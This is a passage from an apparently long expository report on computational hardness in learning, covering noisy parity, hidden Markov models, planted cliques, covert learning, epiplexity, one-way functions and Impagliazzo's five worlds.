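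1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of three labels is right 56% of the time, and the sum of ten is right 50.05% of the time. Elimination on 1,000-bit strings typically adds about 500 labels to determine each position, so the probability that the result is right is only about 2⁻⁵⁰¹ above one half.

Noisy data can still identify the true subset. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the true subset mismatches about a quarter of them, while any other subset mismatches about half. A calculation like the earlier one gives about 10,100 examples for 1,000 positions as enough to make the true subset the best fit, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that another subset fits as well. But the obvious way to find it, scoring all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, would take far too long.

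Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which cuts the strings into blocks and gathers so many examples that large numbers of them agree on the last block. Adding two strings that agree there turns that block to zeros. After doing the same for every block but the first, the learner can find a string with a single 1 that is the sum of only a few original examples. The sum of those examples' labels is then right noticeably more than half the time, so repeating the process and taking a majority vote determines whether the position of that 1 affects the label.

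The running time is 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. This is only slightly better than 2ⁿ. If the learner cuts 1,000-bit strings into five blocks of 200, it adds only 16 labels, but a single pass uses about 8 × 10⁶⁰ examples. The method saves computing time by using far more data than the problem needs. With only slightly more than n examples (n^(1+ε), for a small constant ε), the best time that *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* reports is 2^O(n/log log n), a result Vadim Lyubashevsky first obtained in 2005. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and cryptographers build systems on the assumption that none exists.

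For one broad family of learners, the difficulty can be proved without any assumption. A statistical-query learner receives only approximate averages, such as how often the label is 1 among strings whose third bit is 1, and never sees individual examples. That average is one half for almost every secret subset, so it rules out almost none of them, and other averages help little more. Blum and colleagues explain that earlier work had proved that such a learner cannot find parities efficiently, even when every label is correct. Many standard learning algorithms are of this kind. The limit does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it combines individual examples.

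### Hidden states and hidden clusters

Scientists often want to recover a variable that isn't labeled in their data. A hidden Markov model is a standard way to describe such cases. In this model, a system moves at random among unobserved states, and each state emits a visible symbol with certain probabilities. The learner sees many sequences of symbols and tries to reconstruct the process that produced them.

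Mossel and Roch point out in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* that a hidden Markov model with only four states can contain the noisy parity problem. Each state can record the current bit and whether the secret positions so far have held an odd number of 1s. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the running parity for the string 0110 is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The model then outputs the final parity as a fifth symbol, but sometimes flips it.

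The first four symbols are random, and the fifth also looks random to an observer who doesn't know the subset. In a longer version where the final symbol is flipped a quarter of the time, someone who knows the subset can track the running parity exactly and predict the final symbol 75% of the time. A learner with limited computing time cannot do noticeably better than 50%, if noisy parity is as hard as it seems. Yet the running parity is about as simple as a hidden variable can be. It has two values and follows a fixed rule, and nothing else in the sequence helps to predict anything.

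Mossel and Roch also show that many hidden Markov models are learnable in polynomial time. Their method requires the model's transition tables to be nonsingular, or invertible as matrices. These tables list the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The parity model violates the condition because two states with the same running parity but different displayed bits lead to each next state with the same probabilities, so their rows in the table are identical. The difficulty therefore depends on how the hidden process works, and a learner has no reason to assume that a given hidden Markov model is hard to learn.

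Mixtures of Gaussians present a similar problem with continuous measurements. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and a mixture is several of these clouds overlaid. The hidden variable is the cloud each point came from. Suppose the clouds are thin parallel slabs in a high-dimensional space. Viewed along the slabs, the points form evenly spaced stripes. From almost any other direction, the stripes blur into a single bell curve, and there are far too many directions to try.

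Joan Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning such mixtures is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) connects the mixtures directly to learning with errors, or LWE. LWE resembles noisy parity, but the sums are taken modulo a larger number and small errors replace the flipped bits. An efficient method for estimating the density of these mixtures would therefore break LWE, which many cryptographic systems rely on. The argument works only if the number of clouds grows with the dimension. Polynomial-time methods exist for any fixed number of clouds, so these results are less of a concern for a biologist sorting cells into five types than for one who suspects hundreds.

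### A hidden group in a random network

The planted clique problem shows a gap between information and computation that does not come from cryptography. In a group of 10,000 people, a separate coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Then k people chosen at random are all introduced to one another, forming a clique, a group in which everybody knows everybody. The task is to find this clique from a list of who knows whom.

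In a random network of n people, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 27 when n = 10,000. A larger clique was almost certainly planted, and a search with unlimited computing time would find it. The known polynomial-time methods need the planted clique to have about √n members, or 100 in this example.

The square root comes from the random variation in how many people each person knows. People know about 5,000 others on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Belonging to a clique of 100 adds about 50 acquaintances, or one standard deviation. That is too few to identify a member by counting acquaintances alone, but methods that analyse the whole pattern of links can detect the group. Belonging to a clique of 30 adds only about 15, which is too few for these methods to detect the group. For cliques between the two sizes, the network determines who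 the members are, but many complexity theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find them.

Both thresholds describe what happens as n grows, so they are only rough guides at 10,000. A more exact count puts the largest chance clique at about 21. Given enough time, a learner can also find a clique of 60, well below the upper threshold of 100, by picking people three at a time. About one random triple in 4.9 million lies wholly inside the clique. When a triple does, its three members have about 1,300 acquaintances in common, including the other 57 clique members, and 57 is well above 36, the square root of 1,300. Starting from larger sets uncovers smaller cliques, but the computing time grows faster than any polynomial, though much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The gap at 10,000 people is therefore narrower than 27 to 100. It widens as networks grow, and at a trillion people the two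 formulas give 80 and a million.

### What makes a rule learnable again

Learners can do much better when they can choose their own examples. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a learner who can request labels can still find the secret subset of 1,000 positions by using a trick from the easier case of the Goldreich-Levin proof. For each position, the learner requests the labels of a random string and of the same string with that position changed. Comparing the two labels correctly shows whether the position is in the subset 62.5% of the time. With about 500 pairs for each position, or a million requests in all, the learner can identify the whole subset almost with certainty.

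Finite automata also become learnable in polynomial time when the learner can ask about strings of its choice, as Dana Angluin had already shown. Kearns and Valiant observe that, under their assumptions, such questions therefore provably expand what a learner can do. For hidden Markov models, the learner can similarly be allowed to fix the beginning of a sequence and see how it continues. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) shows that the noisy parity model meets its conditions for efficient learning with such samples. This kind of access also matters for copying language models, because they continue any text that a user supplies. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) identifies noisy parity as the main computational obstacle to learning hidden Markov models from random samples and uses conditional queries to overcome it.

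Questions do not always help. The keypad box withstands them by design, as does any cipher that meets Valiant's description.

Hints can make a concept learnable when random examples alone are not enough. Valiant argued that if only simple concepts are learnable directly, a teacher must build complicated ones out of them and "identify, name, and sequence" the intermediate steps, much as a programmer would. In the parity problem, suppose the teacher labels each random string with its running parity after every position as well as its final parity, and a quarter of these labels are wrong. Whenever a string has a 1 at some position, the learner compares the running parities just before and just after it. If the position is in the subset, the two should differ. The comparison is again right 62.5% of the time, and about a thousand random strings are enough to settle all 1,000 positions. With the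 hints, the learner answers a thousand separate yes-or-no questions instead of searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

A learner who has the key doesn't need to search. The key is the secret exponent d in the RSA problem and the subset in the parity problem. A learner can check a proposed subset against a few hundred examples, because the right subset will match about three quarters of the labels and a wrong one about half.

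Knowing how the training examples were chosen can also act as a secret key for learning from them. In *Cryptographic Sensing*, Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2019) ask whether one can learn a natural concept from labelled examples chosen so that they are useless to anyone who doesn't know the reasoning behind the choice. They also ask whether one can measure a physical object without letting an onlooker make sense of the signals. Their answers are partly positive and partly negative.

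The million requests described above would fail this test. An onlooker who saw the paired strings would notice that each pair differs in one position, and could then do the same arithmetic. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) report in *Covert Learning* that every earlier learning algorithm of this kind they know of has the same weakness. They imagine a biologist who wants to learn which molecules bind to a certain protein but works in a laboratory open to the public. She wants to choose experiments whose results inform only her.

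Canetti and Karchmer show how to do this for noisy parities, among other rules. In their version, the secret subset contains about √n of the n positions, and a fraction 1/√n of the labels are wrong. With 10,000 positions, the subset contains about 100, and 1% of the labels are wrong. They assume that learning such a parity from random examples is intractable. The learner can find the subset by asking questions, while a bounded onlooker who records every question and answer gains nothing beyond what some random examples would give him. They prove this by showing that a fast program with access only to random examples could fake a record that the onlooker could not tell from the real one.

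Both end up with the same labelled data, but only she can learn the concept from it, because she remembers how she made up the questions. Canetti and Karchmer also adapted the procedure into a key exchange, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret while others listen.

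## How is structure measured when it depends on the observer's computing power?

The biologist and the onlooker hold the same records, and either could work out the secret rule with unlimited computing time. So by the standard measures of information, the records are equally informative to both. To describe the difference between the two readers, we need a measure that depends on how much computing each can do.

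### Measures that assume unlimited time

The first box's 1,024-bit tape has a Shannon entropy of 128 bits, because the program G made it from a random 128-bit seed and all 2¹²⁸ possible tapes are equally likely. Shannon entropy is roughly the average length of a message under the best possible code, and here the best code replaces each tape with its seed. A bounded observer can't encode tapes this way because it lacks the computing power to find their seeds.

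The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops, however long the program runs. For the tape, it is at most 128 bits plus the length of G, and this bound stays about the same if G prints a much longer tape. A string of coin tosses, by contrast, almost always needs a program about as long as itself. A long pseudorandom string is therefore not random in Kolmogorov's sense, but as Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, testing this takes an unrealistic amount of time.

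Counting only programs that run quickly doesn't solve the problem here, because G is fast and the slow part is finding its seed. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, some strings of N bits can each be printed by a fast program of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time method has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, that would mean a fast program of about a thousand bits exists, but such a method would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits.

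### Pseudoentropy and usable information

Cryptographers needed a version of entropy for bounded observers when they set out to build pseudorandom generators from arbitrary one-way functions. In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) say that a source has computational entropy of at least h bits if no feasible test can tell it from another source whose Shannon entropy is h bits. No feasible test can tell the tape from 1,024 coin tosses, so its computational entropy is 1,024 bits, while its Shannon entropy is 128 bits. They call a generator a pseudoentropy generator when its output has significantly more computational entropy than its input has Shannon entropy, and they use such generators as an intermediate step in building fully pseudorandom ones.

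Usable information is a similar idea for prediction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, where the surprise at an outcome with predicted probability p is log(1/p). The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

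I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's measure. The tape and the string r carry one bit of Shannon information about the lamp, but almost none of it is usable if V contains only the rules that a bounded observer can apply without the seed. Decrypting a message can create usable information, whereas processing data can never increase its Shannon information about anything else. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal representation may hold a lot of information about a variable in such a tangled form that little of it is usable.

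These quantities measure how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to predict that well. An observer learns almost nothing from a string of alternating zeros and ones, which is perfectly predictable, but a great deal from a shelf of novels, which is only partly predictable.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two by describing data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and the second is the actual data, encoded using those probabilities. An outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so a program that predicts the data well makes the second part short, but a more detailed program makes the first part longer.

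The new element is a time limit, T. The program must be able to calculate the probability of any given string, and to generate random strings with those probabilities, within T(n) steps for data of n bits. Among all programs that meet the limit, let P* be the one that makes the expected total length smallest:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data, and E is an average over the data sets that might have occurred. The epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the winning program. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the expected length of the second part.

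Suppose a file contains 10,000 messages. Each one opens with the same 1,000-bit header, chosen once by coin tosses, and continues with 1,000 fresh coin tosses. A program that treats everything as random is very short but leaves 20 million bits to encode. A program that stores the header is about 1,000 bits longer but leaves only 10 million. The second program gives a much smaller total, so the epiplexity is about 1,000 bits plus a small overhead, and the time-bounded entropy is 10 million bits. The header may be useless for anything else. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to any particular task.

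### Pseudorandom data have almost no structure

For a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c and S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

U_k is the random seed, c is a constant, "Poly" stands for any polynomial time limit, and ε(k) is the small advantage a feasible test may have in telling the output from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is only k bits, but to a bounded observer nearly all n bits are unpredictable and there is almost nothing to learn.

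The proof shows that a program that predicted the tape well could be used to distinguish it from coin tosses. Suppose a fast program P usually gave the tape a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰¹⁴, which would save ten bits compared with writing it out. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings can have a probability that high, and 1,024 coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 1/1,024. Checking whether P gives a string such a high probability would then distinguish tapes from coin tosses, which no feasible test can do. Applying the same argument to savings of one bit, two bits and so on, and adding up the results, shows that no fast program saves more than about one bit on average. A program that treats the tape as coin tosses already achieves a total of n + c bits, so the best program's first part cannot be long.

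| Measure, in bits | 1,024 coin tosses | The box's tape |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,024 | 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | usually about 1,024 | at most 128 plus the length of G |
| Computational entropy | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,024 | about 1,024 |
| Epiplexity | a small constant | a small constant |

The tape's entries in the last three rows are idealised, since the theorems concern growing seeds and not seeds of exactly 128 bits.

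### The order of prediction matters

In Shannon's theory, the total uncertainty of two variables doesn't depend on which one we learn first. If X is a random n-bit string and Y = f(X) for a one-way permutation f, the total is n bits either way, because each string determines the other. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy behaves differently. For every constant c and all large enough n,

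H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X | Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y | X) + c log n.

Taken alone, X and Y both look like n coin tosses, so the two unconditional terms are nearly equal. Predicting Y from X takes almost no bits, since a short program can compute f. The gap comes from predicting X from Y. A model that gave the correct X an average probability of p could also generate guesses at X that were right with probability p. One-wayness makes p negligible, and the expected number of bits needed to encode X given Y is at least log₂(1/p). If no feasible method succeeded more than once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, the gap would be at least about 100 bits.

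The card with the 600-digit number has the same asymmetry. If a file lists two primes and then their product, a reader can predict the product exactly. If the product comes first, the reader has to treat the smaller prime as largely random, but after reading it can find the larger one by division.

### Measuring structure with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training neural networks of various sizes. Their quick estimate of epiplexity uses the network's loss, its average prediction error on new data, and adds up how far the loss is above its final level throughout training. The total is small for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, where it falls at once. It is large when the loss falls slowly over a long period. They also use a more rigorous method, which trains a second network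 on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed for every correction. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data sets in the same order.

One set of experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with eight entries, so there are 256 possible rules. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

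Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so the pattern shifts and flips. The networks learned this quickly, and time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, which gave high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide in partly regular ways. Its loss kept falling as the networks received more computing power, and it had by far the highest epiplexity.

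Finzi and colleagues overstate the difficulty of rule 30 when they describe its output as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. An ordinary program can find the final row from the first with 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in an eight-entry table. Even a modest time limit allows this, so under the formal definition the final row has almost no time-bounded entropy given the first row. The experiment measured how hard the prediction was for networks of up to nine layers that had to output the final row directly.

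A further experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out every fourth row along the way. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, writing out the steps gave better results, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Below that point, the direct networks did better, probably because they had learned a growing collection of facts about the travelling shapes. More computing power usually increases the measured structure, but here it eventually reduced it, because a short simulation could replace all those facts.

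To test the theorem about order, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for eight steps and trained networks to predict in both directions. The networks reached the theoretical optimum when predicting forwards, but stayed above it for larger rows when predicting backwards. Eight steps of rule 30, which Finzi and colleagues treat as a conjectured one-way function, are easy to undo when the whole final row is visible. The gap is therefore evidence about what these networks failed to learn, and does not show that the rule is one-way. A cell's next state is its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1. Guessing two adjacent cells of the previous row therefore determines the next cell to the left, and so on around the row. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors. Going back eight steps this way takes time proportional to the length of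 the row.

Chess is a more practical example of the same effect. Networks trained on games with the final position written before the moves predicted the text less accurately than networks trained with the moves first, but they learned more structure from it. After further training, they also evaluated chess positions more accurately, though they did no better at puzzles.

### Guessing the hidden cells

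In the experiment closest to the subject of this report, Finzi and colleagues hid part of the input. They started with rows of 32 random cells and ran rule 30 for four steps. They then deleted the first h cells of the starting row, for every h from 0 to 5, and trained networks to predict the final row, cell by cell, from the cells that remained.

No method could fully predict the final row, because the missing cells had 2^h equally likely settings, so the best possible loss was h bits per row. The networks reached this optimum every time, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as would be expected if they tried every way of filling the gap, ran each candidate forward, and dropped those that conflicted with the final cells already seen. Measured epiplexity also rose, because the networks had to learn how to infer the missing cells, a procedure that played no part in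 producing the data.

With h = 5 hidden cells, there are only 32 candidates, and the computation needed would not have to keep growing exponentially for much larger gaps. After four steps, each final cell depends on nine starting cells (the one in the same place and four on either side). A predictor working along the row therefore needs to track only eight starting cells at a time, or 2⁸ = 256 combinations, however many cells are missing. Beyond about eight hidden cells, the computation an ideal method needs grows only in proportion to h. To keep it growing exponentially, the experimenters would have to increase the number of steps as well. The experiment shows on a small scale how a hidden variable can make prediction computationally demanding, but the task is not equivalent to breaking a small cipher.

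A companion experiment hid variables that were easy to infer. Each example gave part of a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. The networks learned to use the entries they were given and to estimate the others from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was missing, because only a partial table required both skills.

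### What happens behind a cipher

Suppose someone encrypts a large library of books with a pseudorandom pad generated from a fresh random 128-bit seed. Without the seed, the encrypted file has the same scores as a file of coin tosses, with almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A reader who receives the seed can decrypt the file and recover all the structure of the books. The conditional form of the definition covers this case by measuring the structure that an observer who already holds a given string still has to learn.

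A score of almost zero correctly describes what a reader without the key can learn from the file, but it does not mean that the file contains no books. Low epiplexity cannot show that a concept is absent from data, because noise and well-encrypted text look the same by this measure. A later section discusses whether a pattern that nobody can extract is real.

Extra knowledge can also lower the score. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code, because there is less left to learn. Epiplexity therefore depends on the data, the time limit and what the observer already knows.

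The difficulty is more serious when the key stays the same. The keypad box from earlier holds one secret s and lights its lamp according to F_s. A million examples, each with a random 128-bit number and the state of the lamp, make 129 million bits of data. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss needs all 129 million bits to encode the data. A program that stores s can predict every state of the lamp, so it only has to encode the 128 million bits of random numbers. The program itself needs only 128 bits for s, plus the code for the tree.

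Under the formal definition, the program that stores s easily beats the coin-toss program, so the lamp counts as predictable. But no bounded learner can get s from the examples. The program for the messages with a common header also stores a secret string, but a reader can find that string by comparing a few messages. The definition limits how long the program may run, but not the time needed to find it. This makes no difference when every data set has a fresh seed, because no single program can store all the seeds in advance.

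Finzi and colleagues make the same objection to usable information, which limits the time for using a model but not the time for finding it. They say that their own approach covers both. Their neural-network estimate does, because it starts from random weights and counts training as part of the running time. On the keypad data, the estimate should show almost no structure, which is correct for a bounded learner. But the estimate also depends on the type of network, and it showed almost no structure for rule 30 too, which a program of a few lines can predict.

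The theorem that data with high epiplexity exist has the same difficulty. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sequence of data sources grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data. Their proof uses random inputs paired with the outputs of a pseudorandom function under a fixed key. A program that stores the key describes such data well, but any program without it does so for only a negligible share of keys. There are about 2^s programs of up to s bits. As long as that number grows no faster than a polynomial in n, there are keys for which all of these programs fail. The argument therefore works only for s up to a multiple of log n.

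For a million bits of data, log₂ n is only about 20. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is very little structure, far below the growth they estimate for natural data, and that the proof does not identify any particular source that has it. The structure in their proof is also a cipher key, so the data would look like coin tosses to every bounded learner without the key.

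## When does "too expensive" amount to "impossible"?

Most of the results so far depend on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers trust their candidates because many people have tried and failed to invert them, but such evidence has misled people before. In 1868 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, called the Vigenère cipher unbreakable after more than three centuries of failed attempts. As Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* recounts, the German infantry officer Friedrich Kasiski had broken it five years earlier, in a book that few people noticed.

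### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed Sudoku. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question has been open since 1971.

If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because anyone can check a proposed input by running the function forwards (Andrews, 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*). For example, the first box uses G to print a 1,024-bit tape from a 128-bit seed. "Does some seed beginning with 0 produce this tape?" is an NP question, because anyone with such a seed could confirm that the answer is yes by running G on it. A fast method for answering all NP questions would recover the seed one bit at a time, in 128 questions.

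P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. It means only that, for some problem in NP, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, which is called worst-case hardness. A one-way function requires average-case hardness, meaning that every fast algorithm fails to invert it on nearly all random inputs.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass illustrate the difference in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* with the 3SAT problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm gets this right for every list. But suppose the lists are random, with 1,000 clauses for every variable. A given choice satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables the expected number of satisfying choices is (2 × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰)ⁿ, or about (2 × 10⁻⁵⁸)ⁿ.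 A program that prints "no" without reading the list is therefore almost never wrong. It is not known whether a fast program could avoid errors entirely by occasionally declining to answer.

Concealment also requires someone to know the answer. The maker of the box chooses the seed first and computes the tape from it, and so creates a hard problem whose solution they already know. Hard problems might be plentiful even if there were no way to create them together with their solutions.

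### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds that might be ours. Impagliazzo imagines Professor Grouse, who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and wants revenge for Gauss's quick answer. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution Grouse can show to the class.

| World | What is true there | What a maker could hide from a bounded observer |
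|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No seed or rule that the data determine |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Very little, because hard cases are hard to find |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | No seed or rule, though some questions stay hard for everyone |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | The lamp, the keypad rule, and messages between people who already share a key |
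| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of these, and messages between strangers who have only talked in public |

In Algorithmica, a computer could find the simplest program that fits a set of examples. It could work out the keypad box's rule from about 9,300 examples, the number calculated earlier. Impagliazzo expected that a computer could also learn English grammar from correct and incorrect sentences, provided that people use a simple algorithm for it.

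In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss a day to solve, and a year to find one that would take him a month. An eavesdropper could read people's messages by putting in as much effort as the senders did.

In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a fast process for generating hard problems along with their answers. The function from the process's random bits to the problem would be easy to compute, so in Pessiland it would also be easy to invert, and Gauss could use the random bits to find the answer. A concept can therefore be out of reach in Pessiland, but nobody could generate the data together with the key.

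In Minicrypt, Grouse picks x, computes f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss to find an input that gives this output. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can also talk aloud in class and settle on a problem that both of them can answer but Gauss cannot, even though he hears every word.

Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, all the public-key systems that people believed secure relied on factoring or closely related number problems. Cryptographers have since developed other systems, many based on lattices.

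Recent announcements have not settled which world we live in. In *Shock, vindication, regret*, a late 2026 interview in The Standard, Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams discuss claims by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI models have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis, proposed by Impagliazzo and Paturi, holds roughly that some NP problems require a search through nearly every possible answer. The three are helping to organise an independent review. Even if the claims are right, these problems may still take more than polynomial time, as factoring does with the best known methods, which are much faster than exhaustive search.

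Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. Software has checked Anthropic's proof, but there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result would not imply P ≠ NP, let alone that one-way functions exist.

### Hiding things and detecting structure

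If someone found a fast way to factor, the other candidate one-way functions might still be hard to invert. In 1985 Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, but it was so artificial that nobody had another reason to study it. Liu and Pass found a natural problem about detecting structure that has the same property.

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because one can run every short program and stop each when its time runs out. Liu and Pass call K^t mildly hard on average if there is a polynomial p such that, for all sufficiently large n, every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomized ones, computes K^t incorrectly on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings. They prove that for any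 constant ε > 0 and any polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average.

Approximate answers are easy because most strings need a program about as long as themselves, so an algorithm that always outputs the string's length is usually close. The hard cases are the few strings that a short, fast program can produce but that don't look as though one could.

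To get a one-way function from this difficulty, Liu and Pass define a function f that reads its input as a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits. f runs the program for the allowed time and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could measure the complexity of a string z by using the inversion to search for a one-bit program that prints z, then a two-bit program, and so on until they found one.

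However, z is a random string, and an inverter might work only on typical outputs of f. The proof addresses this by using the fact that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c. This means that f is less likely than coin tossing to produce any given string by at most a polynomial factor. An inverter that fails rarely enough on the outputs of f therefore can't fail often on random strings. This shows that f is weakly one-way, and Yao's method of combining many instances turns it into a strong one-way function.

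In the other direction, an algorithm that could compute K^t for every string could distinguish the box's tape from coin tosses, because the tape has a short, fast description and coin tosses almost never do. But an algorithm that is right for nearly all strings could still be wrong for every tape, because tapes are a tiny share of the possible strings.

Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses almost none of its randomness. If it stretches 1,014 bits to 1,024 and no two seeds collide, its outputs make up one in every 1,024 strings. An algorithm that is wrong for one string in 10,000 can then be wrong for at most about a tenth of the outputs. For the rest, it would detect a description slightly shorter than chance would allow. (With longer strings, the generator can save enough bits to outweigh the length of its own program.)

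So people can conceal a variable in data that determine it if and only if no feasible method correctly measures, for nearly all strings, the length of their shortest fast description. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem similarly, as a limit on what efficient procedures can recover about a string's description from the string alone. The theorem covers only variables that an efficient process generates along with the data, so it does not apply to the unsolved problems of Pessiland. It also requires surprisingly little difficulty. If every fast algorithm gets these lengths wrong for at least a small share of strings, cryptographers can build a lamp that nobody can predict noticeably better than a coin flip.

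No one has proved either side of the equivalence. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several later results, including one that connects the question to worst-case hardness. If NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating distributional Kolmogorov complexity, a relative of K^t, is NP-hard. A proof that this approximation is NP-hard would rule out Heuristica and Pessiland.

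### Small gaps and physical limits

Some methods protect a secret only through a modest difference in effort between the people sharing it and an eavesdropper. In 1978 Ralph Merkle published a scheme for agreeing on a secret in public. Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. Bob solves one at random and announces its serial number, and Alice looks up the matching key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose, so she has to solve about half a million of them to find the key.

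Alice and Bob do work proportional to n, while the eavesdropper does work proportional to n². At a million steps a second, Bob needs one second and the eavesdropper needs almost six days. At a billion steps a second, she can find the key from an old recording of the exchange in about eight minutes. Alice and Bob can use faster machines to handle more puzzles next time, but they can't protect what they have already sent. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that a quadratic gap is the best possible when a random function is the only source of difficulty.

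Exponential gaps are much larger, but only when the exponent is large enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key for DES, an American standard cipher, in 56 hours. The number of steps needed to break a cipher can also rise abruptly when a designer makes it slightly more complicated. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles its input in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the best published attacks on shortened versions take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. At a billion steps a second, these attacks would take a fraction of a millisecond, 18 minutes and 40 trillion years.

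For a 256-bit key, physics sets a limit on exhaustive search. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of the radiation that fills space, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys. If testing each one erased only one bit, the search would use about 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass to energy by E = mc² would supply about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so the search would require the mass of about 19 million Suns.

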